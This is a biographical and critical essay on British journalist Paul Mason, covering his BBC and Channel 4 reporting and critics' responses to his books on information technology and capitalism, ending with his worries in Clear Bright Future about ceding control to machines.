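# Paul Mason: from BBC Newsnight economics editor to author on technology and capitalism

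## Education, teaching and reporting for the BBC, 1960 to 2013

Paul Mason (born 1960) is a British journalist and author who covered business and economics for Newsnight, the BBC's late-evening current affairs programme, and later for Channel 4 News. His books argue that information technology is fundamentally changing capitalism, and his writing on artificial intelligence (AI) grew out of that argument. His interest in technology predates his television career. He reported on corporate computing in the 1990s, before he covered economics.

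### From music teaching to Computer Weekly

Mason grew up in Leigh, a mining and cotton town in the north-west of England, and went to a Catholic grammar school in Bolton. He studied music and politics at Sheffield University, graduated in 1981 and trained as a music teacher at the Institute of Education in London. Until 1984 he did postgraduate research at Sheffield on the Second Viennese School, the circle of Arnold Schoenberg, Alban Berg and Anton Webern, who stopped writing in major and minor keys in the early twentieth century. He also composed music that he later called "quasi-atonal". In Howard's interview *Paul Mason* (2015), he said he still liked some of it, "but nobody else did and you have to face that truth".

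From 1982 to 1988 Mason worked as a music teacher and lectured at Loughborough University. He then moved to London, where he worked as a special needs teacher, according to the *Biography* on his website. He became a freelance journalist around 1991, when he was about thirty. According to the speakers' agency Performing Artistes, he started on local free newspapers.

In 1995 he joined Reed Business Information, a publisher of trade magazines. He worked there on the construction magazine Contract Journal, the social work magazine Community Care, and Computer Weekly, where he became deputy editor. During the dotcom boom he also launched the magazine E-Business Review and advised on the launch of the website CW360.com.

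Computer Weekly was read by the people who bought and ran large computer systems, and it specialised in projects that had gone wrong. Mason belonged to the team that, according to the agency Performing Artistes, "uncovered a series of IT disasters and controversies". The best known concerned an RAF Chinook helicopter that flew into a hillside on the Mull of Kintyre in June 1994, killing all 29 people aboard. The RAF blamed the two pilots, a finding the government withdrew in 2011. Computer Weekly investigated the engine-control software and whether anyone could rule out a fault in it. It is hard to tell how much of this was Mason's own work, since the agency credits only the team. But it was his first sustained work on computing, and it dealt with institutions that depended on software they did not fully understand.

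He was also a computer enthusiast who had bought a Sinclair Spectrum, a cheap home computer of the 1980s, with his first wage packet. In a talk reported in the Frontline Club's *Paul Mason* (2011), he singled out *New Rules for the New Economy*, a 1997 article by Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine. Mason took from Kelly the idea that the important innovations of the previous decade were in the links between computers and no longer in the machines themselves. He dated a new industrial revolution from that point. Much of his writing over the next fifteen years applied Kelly's idea to protest, journalism and eventually capitalism as a whole.

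### Workers' Power

Mason was active on the far left throughout these years. He joined picket lines in the 1980 steel strike, and miners from Wales and Kent slept on his floor during their 1984–5 strike. Soon after the Soviet Union fell, he went to Russia to try to set up left-wing trade unions. He belonged to Workers' Power, a small British Trotskyist group. Trotskyists follow Leon Trotsky, the Russian revolutionary whom Stalin exiled. They want a workers' revolution that spreads across borders, and they reject the Soviet state Stalin built.

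His own accounts of this vary. When the Evening Standard asked in 2011 whether he had been a member, he answered that it was on Wikipedia, "so it must be true", and would only call himself a former "Leftie activist". In 2015 he told The Independent he had been a "supporter". The same year, when Howard called him a former Communist agitator, he corrected this to "Trotskyist agitator" and added that he now thought those ideas mistaken. In 2016, after BBC producers had found an old film of him, he explained that he had been fighting for working-class communities under Margaret Thatcher and said of being a revolutionary, "I'm not one now", as Steerpike reported in *Paul Mason is reunited with a fellow 'revolutionary Marxist'*.

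Mick Last, a hostile critic from the group Labour Party Marxists, wrote in *Same old ephemeral new* (2016) that Mason was already involved with Workers' Power in 1984 and still involved in 2001. Last had a political motive for stressing the length of the connection, but the dates fit what Mason told Howard, that he had been "very engaged with the left for 20 years" before he went into television at forty. Mason's involvement with the left, or at least the public part of it, ended on the day he joined the BBC, when he was shocked to have to sign an undertaking to stay out of political activity.

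### Newsnight

Mason started at Newsnight in August 2001 and made his first live appearance on 11 September, the day of the attacks on New York and Washington. He then covered the collapse of Enron, an American energy trader that had hidden its debts in off-the-books companies, and of WorldCom, a telephone company that had inflated its profits. He also reported on Hurricane Katrina, gang violence on Merseyside, the social effects of mobile phones in Africa and the rise of indigenous politics in Bolivia, according to the BBC profile reprinted in the Orwell Foundation's *2013 Journalism prize long list*. His reports on China's growth won the Wincott Award for business journalism in 2003, and he won the Diageo African Business Reporting Award in 2007. The Royal Television Society named him specialist journalist of the year for 2012 for his coverage of economic crisis and unrest in southern Europe.

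Later biographies disagree on whether Mason joined Newsnight as business editor or business correspondent, and few date his move to economics. The trade press of the time clears up most of this. Press Gazette's *Paxman* (2007) calls him Newsnight's business correspondent in February 2007, when he spoke for the journalists' union against compulsory redundancies on the programme. Early the next year, Press Gazette's *Stephanie Flanders named BBC economics editor* announced that Flanders would leave her post as Newsnight's economics editor in April 2008. Mason was signing himself economics editor by 6 November 2008, so he took over between those dates, just before or during the worst banking crisis since the 1930s.

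When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008, Mason reported live from outside its New York headquarters. On the morning of 8 October, he was inside 10 Downing Street as civil servants finished a plan, put together in 48 hours, to rescue the British banks.

Much of Mason's job at Newsnight was explaining economics in plain language. At a London conference in 2012, described in O'Brien's *Crash! Slump! Bust!* (2012), he recalled the programme's editors arguing over whether they could use on air the term "quantitative easing", which means a central bank creating money to buy bonds. They decided they needed the term, then sent a crew out to ask people in the street whether they knew it. When Newsnight won a Plain English award in December 2008, Press Gazette's *Economics explained with Newsnight's plain-speaking Paul Mason* (2008) quoted a dense passage on bank capital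 ratios from his blog and wondered what the losing entries were like.

Mason told Howard that his method resembled that of a scrum half in rugby, the small player who has to stay close to the big forwards and talk them into giving up the ball so that he can pass it to the backs. In Mason's view, a business reporter similarly stays close to an elite he may not care for, speaks bluntly to its members about what worries them, and passes on what he learns.

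Mason's blog was as important to him as his broadcasts. He began blogging before the G8 summit at Gleneagles in July 2005, using an outside service and largely disregarding the BBC's rules, according to *Blogging at the BBC*, an account from that summer. Someone in the BBC's IT department told him that a blog was not "in the BBC universe". That first site closed on 12 July, but Mason kept blogging under the name Idle Scrawl and received two Orwell Prize nominations for the blog. He said that it veered "from house prices, to global poverty", with some abuse of the England football management. He also broadcast from Second Life, an online virtual world, in 2006, before anyone else on British television had done so.

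Mason valued being corrected by readers of his blog. In December 2010 he wrote a post called "Dubstep rebellion" about student protests in London. He told the Frontline Club that within about two hours a reader had sent a detailed refutation, saying the music on the march was grime, a different genre. Within a day somebody had produced a playlist of the ten tracks.

### Labour history and the crash

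His first book, *Live Working or Die Fighting* (2007), came out of his reporting on workers in poor countries. It sets episodes from labour movement history alongside the lives of people who had recently moved into factories and slums in Asia, Africa and Latin America. The title is the slogan of the silk weavers who revolted in Lyon in 1831. Mason argued that globalisation had created a new worldwide working class, which faced many of the same problems as the first but knew almost nothing about how the first had dealt with them. The book was longlisted for the Guardian First Book Award, according to the RSA's *Paul Mason*.

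*Meltdown* (2009) is Mason's account of the financial crisis. He had made the case briefly five months earlier in a New Statesman essay, *A last chance* (Mason, 2008), which attacked neoliberalism, the doctrine that free markets should organise as much of life as possible and that the state should do little beyond light regulation. In his account, neoliberalism also involved a belief that state action for social justice is futile and a readiness to see settled institutions and communities destroyed.

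Mason traced the financial crisis back to pay. By 2008 the average American male worker earned less in real terms than in 1979. Household debt had meanwhile risen from 46 to 98 per cent of GDP in America, and from 20 to 80 per cent in Britain over thirty years. Borrowing kept up the spending that wages no longer supported, and it enriched the lenders. Financial firms made 14 per cent of American corporate profits before tax in the 1960s and 39 per cent by the time Mason wrote. Governments had removed controls on the theory that lenders' self-interest would protect their shareholders. Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US central bank, admitted to Congress in October 2008 that it had not. Deregulation let the debts become dangerous, but Mason thought the deeper fault was "the replacement of high wages by high debt". If he was right, better rules would not be enough, because something other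 than borrowing would have to pay for growth.

Mason acknowledged gains under neoliberalism. Between 1982 and 2002, the number of people living on less than two dollars a day fell by 52 per cent in Asia and 30 per cent in Latin America, though it rose slightly in Africa. He thought neoliberalism had lasted because it described real improvements in many people's lives.

Mason saw three ways out. Governments could revive a "hair shirt" version of the old model, with public spending temporarily replacing consumer debt and somewhat tighter regulation. They could give up on high growth, as many greens wanted. Or they could follow Hyman Minsky, an American economist who held that unfettered finance routinely produces crises. Minsky proposed bringing the banks into public ownership while leaving the rest of the economy private. Mason leaned towards this option. The Downing Street rescue had shown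 that banks could be taken over in two days, but he warned that the G20 leaders due to meet in Washington that month did not want to keep the banks they had just taken over, and that their summit could produce the "hair shirt" option at most.

That forecast has held up fairly well. Regulators tightened the rules on bank capital, and the British state sold its last shares in Lloyds in 2017 and in NatWest in 2025. In 2016, Last claimed that events had already falsified the predictions of Mason's first three books, but gave no examples, and the claim looks wrong about this forecast.

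The essay's passage on information matters more for Mason's later work than anything in it about banks. He wrote that the most fundamental change of the period was that "information has become a primary factor of production", and that nobody had a proper theory of the resulting "info-capitalism". He compared the neoliberal decades to the years between Richard Arkwright's first cotton mill at Cromford, in 1771, and the Factory Act of 1844. Mill owners had insisted that regulation would ruin them, but industry took off after Parliament imposed it. Mason suggested that new rules might do the same for info-capitalism, "if the parallel is valid". The parallel is weaker than he implied, because he wrote that the reforms abolished child labour, when the 1844 Act let children work half-days from the age of eight. In 2008 Mason expected information technology to revive capitalism, provided that governments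 set limits, but seven years later he argued nearly the reverse in *PostCapitalism*.

### Graduates and networks

The third book also began as a blog post. In February 2011, while Egyptians filled Tahrir Square and British students occupied their universities, Mason published "Twenty reasons why it's kicking off everywhere". In *When blogging beats broadcasting*, the novelist John Lanchester recommended it to readers of the London Review of Books as "an absolute corker". The first reason was "a new sociological type: the graduate with no future", and the second was that this graduate had access to social media.

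*Why It's Kicking Off Everywhere*, which Verso published around the turn of 2012, attributes the new protests to graduates' poor prospects and to social networks. Universities had turned out large numbers of young people who expected a better life than their parents', and the crisis left them with poor jobs or none. Earlier generations had needed a party or a union, with officials, premises and a newspaper, to act together. The new protesters could find one another on Facebook, spread news on Twitter faster than a government could deny it, and assemble a crowd without electing a leader. Mason saw this pattern in Cairo, Athens, Madrid and the Occupy camps, and took it as evidence that networks had shifted power from hierarchies to individuals. In 2012 he also published a novel, *Rare Earth*, a satire on Western attitudes to China.

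Reviewers liked the reporting more than the theory. In The Observer, Ian Birrell objected that Mason had fitted the events to his politics by making neoliberalism a key cause of the Arab Spring. The objection has some merit, since Egyptians and Tunisians were rising against police states, and grouping them with indebted students in London means playing that down.

Last criticised the networks themselves. He argued that movements of this kind "make a big splash for a little while" and then vanish, and asked, "Where is Occupy?" The mass parties of the twentieth century grew slowly and won lasting gains. Labour, founded in 1900, took 22 years to become a contender for power, and the Brazilian Workers' Party took a decade to pass 10 per cent of the vote. Events mostly supported Last's argument. The Occupy camps in New York and London lasted less than five months, and in July 2013 the Egyptian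 army removed the president elected after the revolution. This is strong evidence against the idea that power had moved permanently, but it does not undermine Mason's explanation of why the protests started or why they spread so quickly.

Mason had noticed part of the problem at the time. In 2011 he told the Frontline Club about a leading blogger of the Egyptian revolution who had never heard of Gamal Abdel Nasser, Egypt's president for most of the 1950s and 1960s. He also described British activists who used the hashtag #solidarity without knowing of the Polish trade union Solidarity. He thought journalists could supply the missing history. By November 2016, three years after leaving the BBC for Channel 4 News, he had gone further. In the article that provoked Last, he accepted that an electoral party could not turn itself into a social movement, because its structure has to mirror constituencies,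 councils and parliament, and he asked only that Labour learn from the movements.

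## Channel 4 News, PostCapitalism and leaving television, 2013 to 2016

In August 2013 Mason left the BBC to become culture and digital editor of Channel 4 News, the evening programme ITN makes for Channel 4. The Drum's *Newsnight's Paul Mason makes move to Channel 4 News* (2013) quoted the programme's promise of a "wide and free ranging" remit, covering cultural life and a decade of "culture wars and social change". In June 2014 he succeeded Faisal Islam as economics editor, and told Press Gazette he had enjoyed an agenda that ranged "from Greek fascism to Morrissey's autobiography".

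### Gaza and Greece

That summer Mason reported from Gaza during the war between Israel and Hamas. He described a night of air strikes in a blog post of 29 July 2014, reprinted in Mason (2018), *Poscapitalismo. Guía para el futuro presente*, a reader for a museum in Madrid. Israel was firing laser- and satellite-guided weapons at single targets, in what he called "the first space-enabled bombardment of a modern city". He accepted that somebody who knew the hardware could call the strikes "pinpoint", but people on the ground did not know what the next one would hit, so they felt it could hit anything. Four days later the team was at al-Shifa hospital, where, according to Channel 4 News' *Gaza-Israel live* (2014), patients lay two to a bed and families camped in the grounds for safety.

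In January 2015 Greek voters elected Syriza, a radical left party that had promised to end the spending cuts tied to the country's bailout loans. By July the banks had closed and the government had accepted further cuts. Prospect's *Paul Mason's guide to a post-capitalist future* (2015) credited Mason with "near-ubiquity" during the crisis, whether he was talking to the prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, or dodging missiles in a clash between anarchists and police.

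He and the director Theopi Skarlatos also filmed the negotiations from Syriza's side for a four-part documentary, *#ThisIsACoup*, which Mason produced and narrated. The first episode appeared online on 15 December 2015. Its distributor, Field of Vision, described the series as the story of how the EU "destroyed the first radical left government in modern history", a claim Mason could hardly have made on Channel 4 News.

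### Why the fifth wave did not come

Mason gave an early version of the argument of *PostCapitalism* on 23 May 2014, in a lecture published as *Keynes and our grandchildren* (Mason, 2014). In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes had predicted that by 2030 people in advanced countries would live four to eight times better, and that the main problem left would be how to use their free time. Mason calculated that British output per head was still less than four times its 1930 level, and would not reach eight times that level until about 2054 at the growth rate of 1992 to 2008. He blamed depression, war, inequality and an ageing population, as well as a less familiar cause, an abundance of information and labour that the economy could not make use of.

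*PostCapitalism*, published in July 2015, fits this into a history of capitalism since 1790. Its framework comes from Nikolai Kondratiev, a Soviet economist whom Stalin's police shot in 1938. Kondratiev thought capitalism moved in long waves of about fifty years, each rising and declining with a set of technologies. Mason counts four waves: 1790 to 1848 (steam, factories and canals), 1848 to the mid-1890s (railways and the telegraph), the 1890s to 1945 (electricity, steel and the telephone), and the late 1940s to 2008.

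In Mason's account, a wave starts when cheap capital has piled up in the financial system and investors put it into new technology. Profits and wages rise for about 25 years. Then markets fill up, profits fall, and employers try to restore them by cutting pay and replacing skilled workers with cheaper ones. If workers resist, employers cannot survive by paying low wages, so capital leaves production for finance and eventually pays for the next set of technologies. British factory owners, for example, tried wage cuts after the slump of the late 1820s and faced the Chartist movement and the general strike of 1842. The state then repealed the Corn Laws and passed factory acts, and a new wave began.

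Mason argues that this mechanism failed for the first time in the 1980s. Governments had used mass unemployment to break the unions, so companies could keep profiting from low pay. After 1989, the opening of China and the former Soviet bloc doubled the global labour supply and prolonged the decline. The fourth wave should have given way to a fifth, but it continued until the crash of 2008.

There is little historical evidence for this. Three completed waves are a small basis for a rule, and economists have known since Kondratiev's time that smoothing random numbers can produce waves. Mason cites research by Andrey Korotayev and Sergey Tsirel, who found the waves in unsmoothed GDP figures, but their finding would not confirm his explanation of the waves.

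Rob Lucas, in New Left Review (2016), admired the book's ambition but asked how anyone could tell whether information technology was holding back a fifth wave. Growth might instead be weak because rich economies had moved into services, because companies paid shareholders rather than investing, or because populations were ageing. Since Mason also held that much of the new economy went unmeasured, Lucas suspected nobody could settle the question, and asked whether some non-monetary measure might help.

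In a speech in Barcelona on 7 October 2016, published as *Paul Mason delivered this Keynote at Barcelona Initiative for Technological Sovereignty* (Mason, 2016), Mason suggested counting the hours people work for the state, for the market and for no wages. The count would show whether unpaid production was growing, but not whether it was causing weak investment.

### Prices and property

Mason took his theory of information from the American economist Paul Romer, who published it in 1990. A computer program is a non-rivalrous good, which means that one person can use it without leaving less for others, unlike a loaf of bread. Its marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, is close to zero. Competition normally pushes prices down towards marginal cost, which for a program would be too low for its maker to stay in business.

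Suppose a program costs £1 million to write and 1p to copy. The average cost per copy, including the writing, is £1,000.01 for 1,000 copies and 11p for 10 million. But rivals who are free to copy the program only have to recover the 1p, so they can undercut a developer who charges 11p. Once the price falls to 1p, the developer can't recover the £1 million, however many copies it sells. Somebody therefore has to stop the copying, or fund or do the writing outside the market, as governments, charities and volunteers sometimes do.

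With a legal monopoly and a price of 99p, the same developer breaks even after about 1.02 million copies and makes a profit of £8.8 million on 10 million. Much of that profit is economic rent, which is income earned by controlling something scarce, beyond what was needed to get the program written. Mason's favourite example was Apple's iTunes store, which charged 99p for almost any song. He took the uniform price as a sign that market forces hardly worked there.

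The monopoly also harms users, as the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. Somebody who would pay 50p for the program goes without it at 99p, although an extra copy costs only 1p. Intellectual property makes information artificially scarce, and Arrow pointed out that the better the property right works, the more people go without. Mason concluded from this that an economy that made full use of information could not have a free market or absolute intellectual property rights.

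That much follows from Arrow, but it does not show that capitalism is in danger. Arrow concluded that governments or other non-profit bodies should pay for research. In Romer's model, monopoly profits pay for new ideas and the economy keeps growing. Mason therefore needed a separate reason to think the monopolies would fail. In his Guardian essay of July 2015, which Hakimi Zapata excerpted in *Welcome to the Post-Capitalist Era*, he wrote that the technology giants "cannot last", because they privatise information that people need to use freely.

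Andy Newman, an engineer, disputed this in *No, robots are not going to take all the jobs* (2017), published on the Labour website Left Futures. He accused Mason of confusing the cost of making one more unit with the cost of a product over its lifetime. Companies recover their development costs by charging a premium while a product is new, helped by patents, secrecy and brand names. Later the price falls and production moves to countries with lower wages. Newman thought software was no different in this respect.

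The charge of confusion is unfair. Mason had said in Barcelona, in a passage Newman partly quotes, that capitalism responds to free copying with patents and monopolies. His complaint was that market relationships now had to be "imposed each morning by lawyers and legislators". Their real disagreement is over whether this arrangement can last, and so far Newman has the stronger case. Lawyers and legislators have imposed property rights for centuries, and Apple, Google and Amazon are far bigger than they were in 2015.

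### Labour, machines and the general intellect

Mason extended this argument from things people can download to physical goods by using Marx's labour theory of value, in which the value of a good depends on the labour that society needs to produce it. In this theory, a machine only passes on, bit by bit, the labour that went into making it, and adds no new value. If a machine took 10,000 hours to build and makes 100,000 chairs before it wears out, it passes on six minutes of labour to each chair. If it lasts twice as long, it passes on three minutes. Software never wears out and costs almost nothing to replace, so the share it passes on shrinks towards zero. Mason argued that as software takes over more of the work of machines, the value of everything they make falls, and so does the value available for wages and profits.

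In his Keynes lecture, Mason said an engineer had told him that the tail fin of the Tornado jet went through 12 stress tests in the 1970s, while the team behind its successor, the Typhoon, ran 186 million on computers. This shows how much information can reduce the cost of design. But a Typhoon still cost tens of millions of pounds, because nobody can copy an engine or an airframe for almost nothing.

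The argument about prices does not depend on Marx, as Mason said in Barcelona, because the £1 million program fails in a competitive market under ordinary economic assumptions. He needed the labour theory for the larger claim that profits would disappear across the economy. Lucas's objection was that cheaper machines, materials and labour also cut employers' costs and might revive profits. Capitalism could then decline for a very long time without ending.

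Mason found support for the larger claim in the "Fragment on Machines", a passage from Marx's notebooks of 1858. Marx imagined that production would come to depend less on hours of labour than on the "general intellect", society's shared knowledge acting as a productive force. Mason read this as a forecast of the information economy and its clash with private ownership. Lucas thought Marx was more likely thinking of the power loom and the self-acting spinning mule. Knowledge of how to run those machines was already spreading from mill to mill.

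Mason was still defending his reading in Bellver's *Entrevista a Paul Mason* (2018), where he said that Marx's notebooks described technology itself destroying capitalism, and that scholars had built whole careers on denying it. Lucas is more convincing as a historian, but the economics of copying software stays the same even if Marx was thinking only of cotton mills, so this part of the dispute matters less than the space both men gave it suggests.

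### Wikipedia and paid work

Mason's other sign of change was that people had begun to produce useful things together without a market or managers. In his July 2015 essay he cited Wikipedia, whose volunteers had put commercial encyclopedias out of business and deprived the advertising industry of an estimated $3 billion a year. In Barcelona he told his audience to ask their technical staff how much of their software depended on free tools maintained by a community.

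Owen Hatherley, in the London Review of Books (2016), suspected that Mason had not edited Wikipedia much. Its rules forbid original research and demand citations, so volunteers mostly summarise the findings of salaried academics. Hatherley called Wikipedia "a novel packaging" of an old form of knowledge. Lucas added that the hours people gave to free software were surely tiny compared with the paid hours spent on proprietary systems.

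Linux, the free operating system that was Mason's other main example, also fits the critics' case, because by 2015 companies were paying for most of the work on its core. Mason was right that a non-market organisation can beat commercial rivals. But neither example shows such production supporting itself, because outside employers pay the people who do much of the work.

### Automation and the car wash

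Mason wanted people to work less, and in 2015 and 2016 he worried more that automation would stall than that it would go too far. In his July 2015 essay, he described the coming wave of automation as "currently stalled because our social infrastructure cannot bear the consequences". In a Guardian column of 17 February 2016, which Wringham (2016) quoted in *Automation Revolution*, he wrote that the "real dystopia" would be for society to take fright at mass unemployment and create "millions of low skilled jobs that do not need to exist".

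His example of such a job was washing cars by hand. At a seminar in Cambridge, recorded in *Paul Mason's Postcapitalism talk and discussion* (2015), he asked how eight men, often without legal immigration status, could undercut a machine. He said he had "no qualms or squeamishness about promoting automation", but that "we have to do it socially".

The car wash is a good example of his theory of wages, because where labour is cheap and unprotected, nobody has a reason to buy the machine. It is hard to reconcile with another claim he made at the time, that information technology automates work faster than people can invent new work. He based that claim on Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, two Oxford researchers who estimated in 2013 that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation. Their estimate concerned what computers might become able to do, not how many jobs would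 be left. When the February column appeared, the British employment rate was at a record of about 74 per cent and productivity had barely grown since the crash. Those figures suggest too little automation, as Mason himself argued in his better passages.

Newman attacked the column's description of work. Mason had written that passengers on a business flight, switching between spreadsheets, films and email, were in effect in a factory where nobody set a timer. Newman replied by listing the people who worked to timetables to keep the aircraft flying, including its crew, baggage handlers and air traffic controllers. He thought Mason had generalised from his own working life.

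Newman also rejected the idea that there was a fixed amount of work for machines to use up. He argued that as goods got cheaper, people would spend more on craft food, sport and entertainment, and governments could use taxes to make care work a well-paid profession. Mason had partly anticipated this in his Keynes lecture, citing the French writer André Gorz, who thought capitalism could keep turning human contact into paid services but that such an economy would produce less and less value. Newman's answer is more convincing, because the low pay of carers has more to do with public budgets than with any lack of need for them.

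### The transition and who would bring it about

Mason proposed moving as much activity as possible out of the market and the state to a third, collaborative sector. Governments would break up the technology monopolies or take them over, bring finance under social control, support co-operatives and force down carbon emissions. They would also set a minimum wage of £18,000 a year and pay everybody a basic income of £6,000, so that people could work shorter hours and turn down pointless jobs. In Barcelona, he guessed that this would take "the best part of a century".

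Britain had about 51 million adults in 2015, so the basic income would have cost some £306 billion a year before any savings on existing benefits, or about two-fifths of all public spending. Mason also saw that the money had to come from taxes on the market sector, which the plan was meant to shrink. In Barcelona he therefore called the payment "a one-off subsidy for automation", and he no longer wanted it to be unconditional. Recipients might have to join local groups dealing with problems such as stress or obesity. By October 2018 his outline of the programme included free basic services, such as health, education and city transport, but not the basic income.

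Mason argued that "networked humanity", the educated and connected people he had met in the protests of 2011, would carry this out. Lucas thought this "at most a placeholder for an answer". The plan needed governments that would take on banks, oil companies and technology giants at once, but Syriza had failed to win far more modest demands, as Mason knew well. Hatherley objected that the networked protesters agreed on very little. Some of those in Tahrir Square had preferred a general to an elected Islamist, and the protests in Brazil had easily turned racist. A friendlier review on Left Futures made much the same point and suggested that the unions were still the most likely organisers.

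Hatherley also noticed that when Mason reached climate change, near the end of the book, he suddenly called for state control and planning, "as if speaking from another book entirely". This is a little harsh, because Mason gives the state a large role throughout his programme. But it does expose a weakness, since the plan assigns its most urgent tasks to the institution that his theory of networks covers least.

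In the interview with Bellver, Mason was happy to be called a techno-utopian. He said the utopian communes of the nineteenth century had failed because their members did not have enough to eat and because poverty and factory discipline had left them unable to cope with freedom. In his view, technology had eased the first problem, and a new kind of person was overcoming the second. As evidence he mentioned about 800 projects in Madrid, including community gardens, time banks and anarchist bakeries. He thus answered the charge that people could not live this way, but not Lucas's question about power.

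### Leaving television

British broadcasters must present news with "due impartiality", meaning impartiality appropriate to the subject. Ofcom, the regulator, enforces the rule for Channel 4. Reporters need not give every opinion equal time, but they may not use a news programme to promote their own views on political controversies or current policy. Newspapers and websites have no such obligation, so Mason could write a column for the Guardian and release *#ThisIsACoup* online while he was still economics editor of Channel 4 News.

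Mason went freelance in April 2016, according to the agency Performing Artistes. According to Lucas, he explained at the time that he wanted to take part in the new politics emerging where "the left of social democracy" met more radical groups, including greens. The Isis' *In conversation with Paul Mason* likewise says he left to escape the impartiality rules and take a full part in politics.

Mason's later account puts more stress on campaigning against Brexit. The two reasons are compatible, since the rules would have prevented him from doing either on air, but what he wrote that spring fits the first better. On 16 May 2016, about five weeks before the referendum, he published a Guardian column, *The leftwing case for Brexit (one day)*, arguing that the EU was not a democracy and could not become one, and that the left had good reasons to leave. He advised against leaving that summer because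 Boris Johnson and Michael Gove would control what came next. His opposition to Brexit in 2016 was therefore about timing, and it came only five months after he released a series that accused the EU of destroying an elected government.

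## Politics, columns and Clear Bright Future, 2016 to 2024

After leaving Channel 4 News, Mason campaigned openly for the Labour left. In March 2016 George Osborne, the Conservative chancellor, had called him a "revolutionary Marxist". Mason replied that he was a "radical social democrat" who wanted co-operatives and open-source projects to grow alongside the market and the state, as part of a long transition to postcapitalism. That June, when much of Jeremy Corbyn's shadow cabinet resigned to try to force him out as Labour leader, Mason wrote that he had voted for Corbyn and would do so again.

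In 2019 Mason still called himself "a real Marxist", though he did not call himself a communist, when he spoke to Brooks in *Popular Front 2.0*, an interview for the culture website The Quietus. He could be both a Marxist and a "social democrat" because he took his view of human beings from Marx and his methods (elections, legislation and slow reform) from social democracy.

### Alliances, Labour selections and plays

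When Mason wrote *PostCapitalism*, he saw the eurozone's institutions and Wall Street as the main enemy. In the Guardian on 7 November 2016, the day before Americans elected Donald Trump, he called for bond traders and Trotskyists to march "arm in arm" against the populist right. His model was the communist policy of the popular front. He told Brooks that the Bulgarian communist Georgi Dimitrov had asked the left in 1935 whether it would rather share a government with liberals or sit in a concentration camp. Within a year popular fronts governed France and Spain. These precedents are better evidence that popular fronts can win elections than that they can keep power. As Mason acknowledged, Léon Blum's French government lasted barely a year and Franco overthrew the Spanish one.

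*How to Stop Fascism* (2021) develops the case for such an alliance and defines fascism as a fear of freedom triggered by a glimpse of freedom. The idea draws heavily on Erich Fromm, a German-born psychoanalyst who tried to explain why people submit to dictators in *The Fear of Freedom* (1941). Mason received the Erich Fromm Prize in 2020.

Brexit helped to separate Mason from Corbyn. Mason wanted the softest possible Brexit until July 2018, when Theresa May's Chequers plan convinced him that no version of Brexit would satisfy its supporters. He then began to argue for a second referendum. In May 2019 he told The Beaver, the student newspaper of the London School of Economics, that he was "openly frustrated" with Corbyn for having no clear line. He later criticised Corbyn's record on antisemitism and defence, and by May 2022 he was calling himself a supporter of Keir Starmer. In February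 2024 he backed Labour's decision to drop its promise of £28 billion a year for green investment, because higher interest rates had weakened the case for borrowing.

Mason tried four times to become a Labour parliamentary candidate and never reached a shortlist. He applied in Stretford and Urmston and in Sheffield Central in 2022, and in Mid and South Pembrokeshire in 2023. In May 2024 he applied in Islington North, the seat held by Corbyn, whom Labour had barred from standing for the party. LabourList's *Islington North* (2024) reported that two London councillors made the shortlist and that Mason urged people to "keep Islington North red!" Corbyn stood as an independent and won by more than 7,000 votes.

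He also had two plays staged in 2017. He played himself in *Why It's Kicking Off Everywhere* at the Young Vic in London. *Divine Chaos of Starry Things* follows Louise Michel and other exiles of the Paris Commune, the revolutionary government of 1871, in the Pacific colony of New Caledonia. Mason also uses Michel in *Clear Bright Future* as his example of how to stand up fearlessly for other people.

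### From liberation to control

Mason's writing on technology became darker after 2016. In a keynote speech to a conference on digital capitalism on 3 November 2017, he warned of "digital feudalism", a world of permanent dependence that could amount to a kind of slavery. *Paul Mason on robots, revolt & why capitalism is fucked*, a 2019 interview in Huck, describes him as a long-time cheerleader for technology who had become worried about its use by right-wing authoritarians. "Most people understand the idea that knowledge is power," Mason said, but they had no idea how much power came from knowing 5,000 things about someone.

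His answer began with an essay for the two-hundredth anniversary of Marx's birth, *Why Marx is more relevant than ever in the age of automation* (Mason, 2018). In it he turned to Raya Dunayevskaya, who had been Trotsky's secretary in Mexico and later led the Marxist humanist current in America. Marxist humanists start from the young Marx's idea of alienation, in which people lose control of what they make and so of their own lives. IMHO Journal's *An 'Impulse Towards Freedom'* quotes Mason as writing that anybody who wanted humans to have "the power to limit and suppress the activities of thinking machines" needed a concept of humanity to defend.

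Mason also declared in the essay that "the revolutionary subject is the self". Alex Callinicos replied in Socialist Worker that this was "a form of radical liberalism", arguing that people could only undo capitalism together, through mass struggles and revolutionary parties. IMHO Journal, which follows Dunayevskaya, published a much warmer response but corrected Mason's account of her view of the "Fragment on Machines". He had called the fragment the last piece of her puzzle, but she thought Marx's notebooks made too much of machinery as the basis for ending capitalism, with workers standing alongside production as its "regulator".

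### Stepping "to the side"

Allen Lane published *Clear Bright Future* on 2 May 2019. The title is Trotsky's phrase for the future of mankind. In an extract on Penguin's website, Mason argues that for 200 years industry has moved workers "to the side" of the process, where they watch a machine instead of controlling it. The words "to the side" echo the "Fragment", in which Marx saw this change as a step towards freedom.

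Mason argues that machines' autonomy has so far been temporary and limited. A spinning machine runs by itself until a thread breaks. A program at a border gate compares a traveller's fingerprints with those on file and either opens the gate or calls an officer, but a person wrote that rule and can change it. Once machines can give themselves instructions, people might step to the side permanently.

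"Give themselves instructions" can mean that machines work out how to reach a goal people have set, which machine learning already did routinely in 2019, or that they choose the goal themselves. Mason seems to fear a permanent loss of control to machines with their own goals, but machines can also do plenty of harm when people set a bad goal and don't foresee how the machine will pursue it.

The book's most original argument is about why people might let this happen. Mason asks readers to imagine a machine that runs the country better than the government and thinks more logically than any person. He asks whether they would let it make all the important decisions in their lives, and change their behaviour to anticipate those decisions. He expects them to refuse, then asks them to replace the word "machine" with "market". People have accepted this arrangement for three decades, he says, and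 have learned to treat citizenship and morality as irrelevant to how the world works. He therefore calls free-market ideology a "gateway drug" that may have prepared people to accept machine control within the next hundred years. He sees the political danger as closer, because the free-market system has failed and authoritarian nationalists are ready to use the same technology to stay in power.

Prospect called the book important but "a bit baffling" because of its many diversions, and identified this argument as its core. Eliane Glaser in the Guardian found its account of "our political predicament" thrilling, and Penguin quotes the line to advertise the book.

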